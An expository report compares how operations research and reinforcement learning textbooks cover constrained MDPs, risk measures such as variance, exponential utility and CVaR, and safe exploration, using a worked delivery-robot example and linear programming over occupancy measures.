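# How standard reinforcement learning textbooks treat constraints, risk and safety

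## What constraints, risk and safe exploration mean in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use it to control robots and cool data centres, and AI developers use it to fine-tune language models. In the standard problem, the agent's only aim is to maximise its expected total reward. This aim does not separately address limits on behaviour, rare disasters hidden by a good average, or damage done during learning. Safe reinforcement learning is the specialist field that studies these problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected return in problems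 where reasonable performance or safety constraints also matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Most students, though, start with a general textbook, so what they first learn about limits, risk and harm depends on what that book covers.

Five people wrote the books that matter most here. Martin Puterman is an operations researcher, from the field that deals with planning inventories, maintenance and queues. Dimitri Bertsekas is a control theorist who writes for engineers. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto are computer scientists who came to the subject from artificial intelligence and have a long interest in psychology. Csaba Szepesvári, also a computer scientist, works on the theory of learning algorithms. Their disciplines matter because, as Prashanth and Fu (2018) observe in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, computer scientists developed reinforcement learning while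 control theorists and operations researchers studied risk-sensitive decision problems, and the two groups worked mostly separately for decades. Their vocabulary also differs. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) write "agent" and "environment" where an engineer would write "controller" and "plant".

An author can mention a topic without teaching it, so this report compares the books by the number of pages on a topic, its place in the book, and whether the reader gets an algorithm, exercises and an index entry. Place matters because a topic in the last chapter may never come up in class. Sutton and Barto, for example, recommend in their preface that a one-semester course cover the first ten of their seventeen chapters in order.

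### The standard model

All four authors build on the Markov decision process, or MDP. In Sutton and Barto's version, the agent observes the current state s at each time step and picks an action a. One step later, it receives a reward r and enters a new state s′. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each combination of next state and reward. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

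A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or randomised, with a probability π(a|s) for each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and not on the date or the history. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1, the discounted sum of rewards stays finite even if the run never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). If every run ends, as in a game, γ can equal 1.

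The value v(s) of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Since the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return after that, values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who first formulated the theory in the 1950s:

v(s) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)]

The sum runs over all actions, next states and rewards. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over π. The equation reduces a problem about the whole future to a one-step problem that a computer can solve state by state. Most algorithms in the textbooks solve this equation or approximate its solution.

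In a finite MDP with a single reward, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. With a constraint, the best policy may depend on the starting state and may need to randomise.

An agent that judges policies only by their expected return is risk-neutral. García and Fernández explain that the term applies because this criterion ignores the variance of the return and all finer details of its distribution. Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as a single expected sum of rewards, makes this criterion central to reinforcement learning.

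### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes to its destination. The short route gives a reward of 11 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the robot breaks something on the way and the reward is 1. On the long route, the robot never breaks anything and the reward is always 6. This is an MDP with one state and two actions, and the episode ends after one action.

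The short route has mean 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10 and variance 0.9 × (11 − 10)² + 0.1 × (1 − 10)² = 9. The long route has mean 6 and variance 0. A risk-neutral agent therefore takes the short route. It also prefers the short route if the robot makes repeated trips with γ = 0.9. The Bellman equation for always taking the short route is then v = 10 + 0.9v, which gives v = 100. Always taking the long route gives v = 60.

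If the owner now limits expected breakages to 0.05 per trip, the problem becomes a constrained MDP, or CMDP. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) defines a CMDP as an MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies can do. Here the objective is pay, and the restricted quantity is the number of breakages.

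If the robot takes the short route with probability q, on average it earns 10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q and breaks 0.1q things per trip. The limit requires 0.1q ≤ 0.05, so the best choice is q = 0.5, which means tossing a fair coin before each trip and earning 8 on average. Always taking the short route would exceed the limit, so the best deterministic policy is to always take the long route, which earns 6, or 2 less per trip than randomising.

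The arithmetic is easy because pay and breakages are both linear in q. The same holds in any MDP if we describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is the discounted or average frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. Every expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so operations researchers could solve constrained problems by linear programming.

### Charging for breakages instead of limiting them

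A designer with only ordinary MDP software might use the penalty method, which subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward for each breakage and then solves the problem as usual. The short route is then worth 10 − 0.1λ and the long route is still worth 6, so the two are equal at λ = 40. If λ is lower, the robot always takes the short route and breaks something on one trip in ten, twice the permitted rate. If λ is higher, it always takes the long route and earns 6, although it could earn 8 within the limit. At λ = 40, every mixture of the two routes is worth 6 after the penalty, so no penalty makes the fair coin the owner wants the single best policy.

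A Lagrange multiplier λ is also a penalty per breakage, but with a credit for the permitted amount, so the agent maximises pay − λ × (breakages − 0.05). The best it can do is 10 − 0.05λ when λ is below 40 and 6 + 0.05λ when λ is above 40. This maximum is lowest at λ = 40, where it equals 8, the best return possible under the limit. The multiplier also shows how much the best return would rise if the limit were relaxed slightly. Moving the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would add 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. The right multiplier therefore gives the best value under the limit but doesn't determine the policy.

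A CMDP cannot always be reduced to an ordinary MDP by choosing the right multiplier, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short argument why. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the CMDP, as in the robot example, then solving the MDP formed with the multiplier may well return one of these suboptimal policies.

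Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a less tidy example than the two routes, with the same result. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it must move to one of the sites, and from a site it may stay or return. Choosing every move by a fair coin toss solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. The two requirements could instead be replaced by bonuses for time at the sites, with time at the base earning 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most the movement rules allow. If one bonus exceeds both 1 and the other bonus, the agent stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, all policies tie.

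Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent is running. In the robot example, when the multiplier is below 40, the robot takes the short route and exceeds the limit by 0.05 breakages per trip on average, so the multiplier rises. When the multiplier is above 40, the robot takes the long route and stays under the limit by the same amount, so the multiplier falls at the same speed. The multiplier therefore hovers around 40, and the robot takes each route on half its trips. This is the right mix over time, although the robot never follows the right policy at any one moment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, such a procedure meets the constraints in the long run with probability one, and that the loss of return shrinks as the adjustments to the multiplier get smaller.

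A more practical objection to penalties comes from Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), whose *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* considers processes with error states, such as a chemical plant that may explode. A designer can give the explosion a large negative reward, but cannot know in advance how likely an explosion will be under the resulting policy. Geibel and Wysotzki also think it inappropriate to use one number for both the plant's yield and the harm from an explosion when lives are at stake. They instead keep a separate cost, equal to 1 if a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. The expected total of this cost is the probability of an error, which the user caps directly.

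Their algorithm searches for good deterministic policies by increasing the weight on return relative to risk until the risk exceeds the cap. For the robot, that search would stop at the long route, with a return of 6. The additional 2 it could earn by randomizing matters only if the owner would accept a robot that chooses its route at random.

### Measures of risk

The discussion so far has concerned breakages, but much of the literature uses "risk" to mean the spread of the return. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) introduces this idea with two lotteries. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05, and the other pays 50 for certain. Their means are equal, but most people take the certain 50. A risk measure can express this preference. It is a number that replaces the expected return and reflects the bad outcomes or the uncertainty, as well as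 the mean.

The oldest method is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return. With a weight k on variance, the short route scores 10 − 9k, so the long route scores higher once k exceeds 4/9. García and Fernández note that variance penalizes unexpectedly high returns as heavily as unexpectedly low ones, and that it can understate rare but very severe losses. It can also miss danger entirely, since a route on which the robot broke something every time would return 1 with zero variance. Geibel and Wysotzki found the same problem in a grid-world experiment, where heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than heading for the goal. Prashanth and Fu report that finding the best trade-off between mean and variance in a discounted MDP is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, even when the model is known.

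Exponential utility is easier to work with. Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought it into MDPs in 1972. For a random return X and a risk parameter β > 0 it gives the score

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)]

This is the certainty equivalent, the sure payment the agent would find as good as the gamble. The long route scores 6 for any β. For the short route with β = 0.5, the expectation is 0.9 × e^(−5.5) + 0.1 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.0643 and the score is about 5.49, so the agent takes the long route. With β = 0.1, the short route scores about 9.41 and the agent takes it. The agent's preference switches at β = (ln 9)/5, or about 0.44. As β goes to 0, the score tends to the mean, and as β grows without bound, it tends to the worst possible outcome, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes.

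Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that for small β the score is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. At β = 0.1 this approximation gives 9.55, close to the actual score of 9.41. But at β = 0.5 it gives 7.75, which would lead the robot to choose the wrong route. Some authors put a plus sign in the exponent, in which case negative parameters are the cautious ones.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. The worst tenth of short trips are the ones with a breakage, so the short route's worst-10% CVaR is 1, and the long route is better at 6. For a worst fraction α of at least 0.1, the short route's CVaR is 11 − 1/α. This reaches 6 at α = 0.2, and the short route has the higher CVaR for any larger fraction. (Finance texts often state CVaR for losses, which reverses the sign.) A related measure, value at risk, is the outcome at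 the edge of the worst fraction and ignores what lies beyond it. At the 15% level, the short route's value at risk is 11, the outcome of a trip without a breakage, because breakages make up only the worst 10% of trips.

CVaR and the breakage limit also rank policies differently. The fair-coin policy, which was best under the limit, has a worst-10% CVaR of only 3.5, because half of its worst tenth is breakages worth 1 and the other half is long trips worth 6. A designer has to decide which measure reflects the real concern.

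The worst-case criterion is the most extreme, judging a policy only by its worst possible outcome. It too prefers the long route, and would do so even if the chance of a breakage were one in a million. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger that shows the criterion at its best. Two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, apart from a shared term, and worst outcomes of 44 and 310. Giving up 1 on average to avoid a possible 44 seems sensible. García and Fernández still consider the criterion too restrictive overall, because it lets extremely rare events determine the choice of policy.

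These measures differ in how well they fit the Bellman equation, which affects how easily a textbook can teach them. If the robot makes two independent, undiscounted trips by the short route, exponential utility with β = 0.5 gives 5.49 + 5.49, or about 10.97 when the unrounded values are added. Because these scores add up, they can be calculated step by step. CVaR scores do not add up in this way. One short trip scores 1, but two score 11, because two breakages in a row are so rare that most of the worst tenth contains only one. Two long trips score 12, so the long route is still preferable. Over three trips, the short route becomes preferable, scoring 20.1 against 18. The preference depends on the length of the run, which a recursion over single steps cannot account for.

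According to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), the exponential criterion is the only common risk measure with a recursion like Bellman's, yet practitioners often prefer value at risk or CVaR. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz handle such criteria by enlarging the state to include information about how the run has gone so far, but this leaves a larger problem to solve.

### Three meanings of safety

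"Safe" can refer to several different guarantees in this literature. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. The three distinctions that matter most for reading the textbooks are whether a limit holds on average, whether it holds on every run, and whether it holds while the agent is still learning.

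The robot's limit of 0.05 applies to average cost. Researchers like this form because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the return, so the usual tools also work for it. But the fair-coin robot satisfies the limit and still breaks something on about one trip in twenty. That may be what the owner intended if the robot breaks vases, but not if it breaks people's legs.

A hard constraint must hold on every run, or more precisely with probability one. "No breakages, ever" rules out the short route, since any chance of taking it brings some chance of a breakage. The robot takes the long route and earns 6, which is 2 less per trip than under the average limit. A chance constraint falls between the hard constraint and the average limit. It caps the probability that anything goes wrong during a run. Wachi and colleagues describe it as hard to handle directly. Many researchers instead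 cap the expected number of bad events, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Over two short trips these figures are 0.2 and 0.19, so the substitute is slightly more cautious.

So far, both kinds of limit have applied to the robot's final policy, and the calculations assumed that the robot knows its chance of breaking something on the short route is 0.1. A learning agent does not know this probability. If the robot learns it by taking the short route on each of its first hundred trips, it will break about ten things when the limit allows five, however good its final policy is. Safe exploration means keeping harm acceptably small during learning as well. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy that the agent executes in every episode, including the first, to satisfy the limit under the true dynamics, which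 the agent does not know. The paper notes that many CMDP algorithms guarantee safety only once they have converged and may violate the constraints before then.

Safety during learning and safety on every run are separate requirements. Vignola and colleagues require safety during learning but state their limit as an expected cost, so a single episode can still go badly. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines the two requirements, with constraints that must hold with probability one even during training. A cautious objective does not make the learning process safe either. García and Fernández separate methods that change what the agent maximises from methods that change how it explores, because an agent that explores at random has to enter a bad state before it can label the state as bad. A robot maximising CVaR would still have to break things to learn how often the short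 route leads to breakages.

Vignola and colleagues say that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because no policy can then be certified as safe. They assume a rough model of the environment with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe in every environment consistent with that bound. Their algorithm samples a set of models, accepts only policies that meet a tightened safety limit in all of them, and becomes less conservative as data narrow the range of possible models.

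The robot can do the same on a small scale. If it knows that the long route is harmless and that a short trip causes at most one breakage, it may take the short route with probability 0.05 from the start, because the average would stay within the limit even if every short trip ended in a breakage. Once experience has shown with high confidence that the chance of a breakage is at most 0.2, the robot may raise that probability to 0.25. As its bound on the chance of a breakage approaches the true value of 0.1, the probability can approach the fair coin's 0.5. If the robot did not know that the long route is harmless, it could not justify even its first trip. Under the hard constraint, it may take the short route only if it has learned that the route is safe in some way other than by trial.

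## Constraints in operations research texts, from Derman in 1970 to Puterman's 1994 and 2026 books

Linear programming, which operations researchers used on constrained MDPs, is older than any reinforcement learning textbook. It maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, dates its use on MDPs to 1960, when D'Epenoux wrote the discounted problem as a linear programme and De Ghellinck and Manne did the same for average reward.

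Ten years later, Cyrus Derman published *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. Lodewijk Kallenberg, who found his thesis topic in the book in 1976, lists added constraints as one of its three main elements, along with average reward and applications such as replacing worn equipment. He regards the seventh chapter, "State-action frequencies and problems with constraints", as the starting point for the study of constrained MDPs. His example of a constraint comes from inventory management, where a firm wants to minimise total cost while keeping shortages below a given level. This is more a service standard than a safety limit, but the mathematics is the same as for the robot's breakages.

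Linear programming also had practical advantages. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, pointed out that many industrial firms already had the software, and that the solution shows how the best policy changes when the data change. He knew of no other technique for problems with added constraints.

### The linear programme over occupancy measures

The discounted case is the easiest to derive. Let μ(s) be the probability that a run starts in state s, and let x(s, a) be the policy's occupancy measure, here the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with a visit at time t counting γᵗ:

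x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(state s and action a at time t)

The sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If r(s, a) is the expected reward for the pair and c(s, a) its expected cost, the policy's return, Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), and its total discounted cost, Σ c(s, a) x(s, a), are both linear in x.

Not every set of nonnegative numbers x is the occupancy measure of some policy, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. The flow equation expresses this for each state s′:

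Σ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

The left side sums x over actions to give the discounted visits to s′. The right side adds the visits due to starting in s′ to the arrivals from all state-action pairs, with each arrival discounted by one more step. Adding the equations for all states shows that x sums to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

Every policy satisfies the flow equation. The converse holds too, and the proof also shows how to read a policy off a solution. Given nonnegative numbers x that satisfy the equation, let the policy choose action a in state s with probability

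π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, b)

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. In a state with no visits, any action will do. Now write y(s) for the total of x over the actions in s. The flow equation becomes y(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ y(s) p(s′ | s), where p(s′ | s) is the chance of moving from s to s′ under π. This system has as many equations as unknowns, and because γ is below 1 it has exactly one solution, namely the discounted visits that π itself produces. So x is the occupancy measure of π.

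In a discounted CMDP, policies that use history or the current time therefore do no better than stationary ones. The occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy still satisfies the flow equation, so some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and the same return and costs. Finding the best policy reduces to a linear programme: maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) over nonnegative x, subject to one flow equation per state and one inequality Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d per limit.

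The delivery robot problem with γ = 0.9 has one state and two variables, x for the short route and z for the long one. The flow equation is x + z = 1 + 0.9(x + z), which gives x + z = 10. A limit of 0.05 breakages per trip becomes a discounted total of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the constraint is 0.1x ≤ 0.5. Maximising 10x + 6z gives x = z = 5 and a return of 80. The policy takes the short route with probability 5/10, the same as the earlier fair-coin policy.

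The flow equations do more work when actions affect where the robot goes next. Suppose that after each breakage the robot spends one step in a workshop, earning nothing, and then returns to work. Let w be the discounted visits to the workshop. The two flow equations are

w = 0.9 × 0.1x

x + z = 1 + 0.9(0.9x + z) + 0.9w

Together they reduce to 0.109x + 0.1z = 1. The breakage limit still caps x at 5, which leaves z = 4.55 and w = 0.45. The robot now takes the short route on about 52% of its trips (5/9.55), and its return is 77.3. It can favour the short route slightly because it breaks nothing while in the workshop.

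Each linear programme has a companion, called the dual, in which the variables are prices for the rows of the original. Here the price for a state's flow equation is a value v(s), and the price for the limit is the Lagrange multiplier λ. The dual minimises Σ μ(s) v(s) + λd, subject to λ ≥ 0 and, for every state and action,

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Without the λ terms, this is the Bellman equation for the best policy, with the maximum written as a set of inequalities. For the robot without a workshop, the inequalities reduce to v ≥ 100 − λ and v ≥ 60, and the smallest value of v + 0.5λ is 80, at λ = 40. Standard linear programming software reports this λ along with the solution. With the workshop, λ falls to 34.6 because the robot already loses a paid step after each breakage. That step is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, the discounted pay from a long trip.

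The best policy under a constraint can depend on the start probabilities μ, so the programme includes them and, as Kallenberg notes, the planner has to fix them first. The limit applies to the total over all starting states, and how much of it each one should use depends on how often runs start there.

The programme also assumes that the transition probabilities are known. If the true probability of a breakage on the short route is 0.2, the fair-coin robot breaks 0.1 things per trip, twice the limit, and the solution gives no sign of this. The method is hard to extend to cover such errors. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to MDPs with uncertain models, calls state-action frequencies powerful tools but stops using them once the transitions are uncertain. The set of feasible x then depends on the unknown probabilities, and each flow equation mixes probabilities from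 every state and action, so a planner can't work out the worst case one state at a time. When only the rewards are uncertain, the frequencies remain useful because the return is linear in the rewards.

### Why each constraint adds at most one random choice

If a linear programme of this kind has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, where there are at most as many positive variables as rows. A CMDP with n states and K limits has n + K rows. Every visited state has at least one positive x(s, a), because the agent must take some action there. If all n states are visited, at most K positive variables remain. Each state where the policy randomises has at least one of these extra variables, so the policy randomises in at most K states. Unvisited states add neither positive variables nor rows to the count, so the same bound holds when some states are not visited. When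 K = 0, this gives the familiar result that an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.

The robot with a workshop has two flow equations and one limit, and all three of its variables are positive. That is one more positive variable than there are flow equations, and the extra one belongs to the working state, where the robot chooses between routes. If the owner raised the limit to 1, the robot could always take the short route, which causes only about 0.92 discounted breakages. The unused part of the limit would then be one of the three positive variables, so the policy would be deterministic.

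A policy that randomises in only a few states may still randomise often. The robot has only one state with a choice, but it tosses a coin there before every trip. The bound also doesn't mean that the planner must randomise. In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989), Keith Ross proved the same bound of K for long-run average reward, under a condition on the transitions explained below. He also showed that, for a single constraint, a round-robin type of policy with no randomness is optimal. The robot can alternate between the two routes and match the fair coin's pay and breakages in the long run.

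More recently, *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the counting argument to a risk measure, the CVaR of long-run rewards. Its linear programme has at most n + 2 independent rows, and one of the positive variables is not a frequency, so the optimal policy also needs at most one randomisation.

### Average reward and policies that change over time

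Derman worked mainly with the long-run average reward per step, the natural measure for a machine or a queue that runs indefinitely. The occupancy measure is then the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent takes action a in state s. The flow equation loses its starting term and its discount:

Σ x(s′, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

and the fractions must sum to 1. In the long run the agent enters each state as often as it leaves.

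Whether the rest of the argument holds depends on the structure of the MDP. An MDP is unichain if every deterministic policy has a single group of states that the agent eventually enters and keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. Derman showed that a unichain problem with constraints has a stationary optimal policy if any policy satisfies the constraints. The planner can find it as before, by adding the constraints to the linear programme, solving it, and dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state.

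In a multichain MDP, some policies leave the agent in one of several groups of states, depending on where it started or on chance. Derman and Arthur Veinott's 1972 note *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* gave an algorithm for constrained problems of this kind that breaks the large linear programme into smaller ones. Arie Hordijk and Kallenberg gave a fuller account in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984). They found that in the general case the optimal policy is randomised and nonstationary, so it may have to treat the same state differently at different times.

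The robot example shows why, if changing routes takes a whole step in which the robot earns nothing and breaks nothing. Suppose the robot starts on the short route. The best long-run fractions are half the steps on each route and none spent changing, which would earn 8 per step within the limit of 0.05. No stationary policy achieves this. If the robot changes routes with probability 0.1 at each step, it earns an average of 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 per step. With probability 0.01, it earns 7.92. The average approaches 8 as the probability approaches 0, but at 0 the robot never leaves the short route and breaks twice as much as allowed.

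The algorithm Kallenberg describes solves this by splitting the best fractions into a mixture of deterministic policies, here "stay on the short route" and "change once, then stay on the long route". It then builds a policy with the same frequencies as the mixture at every point in time. The robot therefore tosses a fair coin once, before the first step. In one of Kallenberg's own examples, the policy likewise randomises only at the first step, with probabilities 8/9 and 1/9.

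This policy earns 8 and breaks 0.05 things per step on average, so it is optimal by the problem's definition. But the average is now over the coin toss. Half of all robots that follow the policy stay on the short route forever and break things at twice the permitted rate, while the other half never break anything. An owner with a thousand robots may not mind, but an owner with one has an even chance of breaking the limit permanently. A regulator who inspected that robot after a year would not be satisfied that it had met the constraint in expectation.

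Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies*, give a policy that avoids this. In their example, which has the same structure as the robot with slow changes, the agent stays in each state longer and longer before moving to the other. The robot could make one short trip, then two long ones, three short ones and so on. After a hundred such blocks it has made 2,500 short trips and 2,550 long ones, and has changed routes only 99 times. Its expected average reward by then is about 7.83 per step and continues to approach 8. Every robot that follows this schedule approaches the limit of 0.05, not only the average across robots. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that such policies exist whenever the agent can get from any state to any other, leaving aside states that it abandons for good under every policy. With probability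 one, the frequencies in the actual run converge to the target, and the probability of a deviation of any given size falls exponentially with time.

These constructions are harder to use than those for the unichain case. Kallenberg calls the mixture algorithm "unattractive for practical problems" because it has to list every deterministic policy. The robot has only four, but an MDP with twenty states and two actions in each has more than a million. He therefore gives conditions under which a stationary policy is enough, and ways to search for one. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2002) later simplified the solution to two stationary policies, with a switch from one to the other at a random time. Discounted problems need none of this, because a stationary optimal policy always exists if the limits can be met. Kallenberg describes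 their analysis as much easier.

### Puterman's 1994 textbook

Most students of operations research who have met this material did so in Puterman's 649-page *Markov Decision Processes* (1994). INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, gave the book a prize, and the citation in its *Past Awards* calls it "encyclopedic" and "quickly emerging as the standard reference in the field". Because the book tried to cover everything, it is a fair test of how much space a comprehensive text gave to constraints.

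Puterman's 1994 book covers constraints in Section 8.9, "State Action Frequencies, Constrained Models and Models with Variance Criteria", which runs from page 398 to page 411 in the chapter on average reward. Six of those pages are preliminaries, about four are on constraints, and about four are on variance. The section follows eight others in its chapter, including those on value iteration and policy iteration, the two standard algorithms, so an instructor could easily stop before reaching it.

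Puterman's placement of constraints under average reward is odd, because discounted constraints are simpler. Section 6.9 of his chapter on discounted problems spends eight pages on linear programming, covering the formulation, the link between corner solutions and stationary policies, and an example. No heading there mentions constraints, although a reader would need to add only one inequality to solve a discounted CMDP. A student can therefore finish the discounted chapter, the one closest to the usual reinforcement learning problem, without seeing a constraint. Some teachers do cover constraints at that point. The course notes *Linear programming formulation*, updated in March 2026, list constrained MDPs as a topic of their discounted linear programming chapter. Puterman probably put constraints under average reward because Derman had, and because much of the research he was collecting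 used that criterion.

The next chapter, Chapter 9 on multichain models, also has linear programming sections but no heading for constraints. Hordijk and Kallenberg's nonstationary policies fit the subject of that chapter.

In Section 8.9.1, Puterman establishes which long-run frequencies are possible. Mannor and Tsitsiklis cite his Theorem 8.9.3 for the central result that, for a given starting distribution, the frequency vectors policies can achieve are exactly the weighted averages of those that stationary deterministic policies achieve. Memory and randomisation therefore add only these averages. The original robot has two deterministic policies, with frequencies (1, 0) and (0, 1), so all its achievable vectors lie on the line between these two points. In the unichain case, the achievable vectors are also exactly the solutions of the flow equations, and each can be achieved by some stationary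 policy.

Section 8.9.2 then adds a limit on average cost. The limit is one more linear inequality in the frequencies, so the constrained problem is a linear programme whose solution is stationary and, in general, randomised. This is Derman's 1970 result in Puterman's notation. A reader can use it to compute the fair coin for the robot, or the cheapest maintenance plan that keeps machines running 95% of the time.

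The pages on variance in Section 8.9.3 use the same frequencies for a different purpose. For a stationary policy that stays within one recurring group of states, the frequencies determine the variance of the reward per step as well as its mean, as *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves in a short lemma. If m(s, a) is the expected square of the reward, the variance is

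Σ m(s, a) x(s, a) − (Σ r(s, a) x(s, a))²

The squared term makes this quadratic in x, so a limit on variance cannot be added as another row of the linear programme. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, its mean reward is 6 + 4q and its expected squared reward is 36 + 73q, so the variance is 25q − 16q². This is 0 at q = 0 and 9 at q = 1, but about 9.8 at q = 0.78. Mixing a safe route with a risky one can make the reward more variable than the risky route alone, because the choice of route also shifts the reward between 6 and 11. Under a variance limit of 9, the robot may take the short route always or with any probability up to 0.5625, but not with a probability between 0.5625 and 1.

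If the designer instead subtracts k times the variance from the mean, the robot maximises 6 + 4q − 25kq + 16kq². This curve bends upwards, so its maximum is at q = 0 or q = 1. In any unichain MDP, a variance penalty likewise makes the objective a convex function of the frequencies. Such a function reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are deterministic policies, so a variance penalty never requires a randomised policy, though a constraint on expected cost may.

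Minimising variance is simpler if the mean is fixed beforehand, because the squared term is then constant and the rest is linear. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, obtained a comparable result for discounted problems. Among policies with the required mean, minimising variance is equivalent to solving an ordinary MDP with a new reward function and a new discounted criterion, and a deterministic policy is again sufficient.

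This variance measures the spread of single-step rewards, which can be a poor guide to the risk over a whole run. Suppose two machines each earn 10 on half of all days and 0 on the other half. One alternates daily, and the other keeps the same output for a hundred days on average before changing. Both have a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, but only the second is likely to leave its owner without income for months. The variance of the total reward would show this difference, but it cannot be calculated from frequencies alone.

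Wiley's description of Puterman's 1994 book lists constrained models and "models with risk sensitive optimality criteria" among the recent research advances covered. In the table of contents, variance is the only topic that fits the second phrase. No heading contains the words "risk" or "utility", and Chapter 10, "Sensitive Discount Optimality", is about choosing between policies when the discount rate approaches 1, not about risk. The exponential utility that Howard and Matheson had brought into MDPs 22 years earlier has no section. The eleven sections of Chapter 8 share about four pages of bibliographic remarks and eight pages of problems, so constraints have no separate set of exercises.

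Five years later, Altman (1999) published *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a 256-page book about a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others, such as delays or lost messages, within limits. The discounted and average-cost chapters each have a section on the number of randomisations, and researchers still cite the book for that count. For example, *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses Altman's theorems to show that an optimal rule for assigning patients to treatments needs no more random actions than there are constraints.

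### The successor by Puterman and Chan

Puterman has since written a new textbook with Timothy Chan of the University of Toronto. Cambridge University Press describes it as an up-to-date successor to the 1994 book and lists it at 780 pages. Puterman and Chan submitted the manuscript in September 2025, according to CAIDA (2025), an AI research centre at the University of British Columbia. The planned publication date then moved from June 2026 to 31 July and, in a later listing, to 31 August.

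*Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022), in an early version of its second chapter, introduces risk through expected utility, in which a decision maker assigns a number u to each possible sequence of rewards and maximises the expected value of u. It then compares a certain $100 with an even chance of $0 or $200. A risk-neutral person is indifferent. Someone with utility √r prefers the certain sum, since √100 = 10 and half of √200 is only about 7.1, while someone with utility r² prefers the gamble. The chapter also gives the example of a football coach, who may take risks when behind near the end of a game and play conservatively when ahead, and refers the reader to an exercise.

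They then write that the book's models "will focus on decision making by risk neutral decision makers", as most of the literature does. They warn that a policy that is optimal for one utility function may not be optimal for another. The student therefore learns that risk aversion can change which policy is optimal, but gets no method for finding that policy.

Puterman and Chan mention that utility is often additive, meaning that the decision maker applies a function u to each period's reward and adds up the results. This method would have been easy to include, because maximising the expected sum of u(r) is an ordinary MDP with u(r) in place of r, so every algorithm in the book would still work. Its usefulness would be limited, though. With utility √r the robot still takes the short route, which scores 0.9 × √11 + 0.1 × 1, or about 3.08, against √6, or about 2.45, for the long route. Additive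 utility also ignores whether bad periods come together, so it would rate the two machines with the same long-run frequencies equally, apart from any effect of discounting. The football coach cares about the final score, so utility has to apply to the total, and either the state has to include the score so far or the utility has to be exponential.

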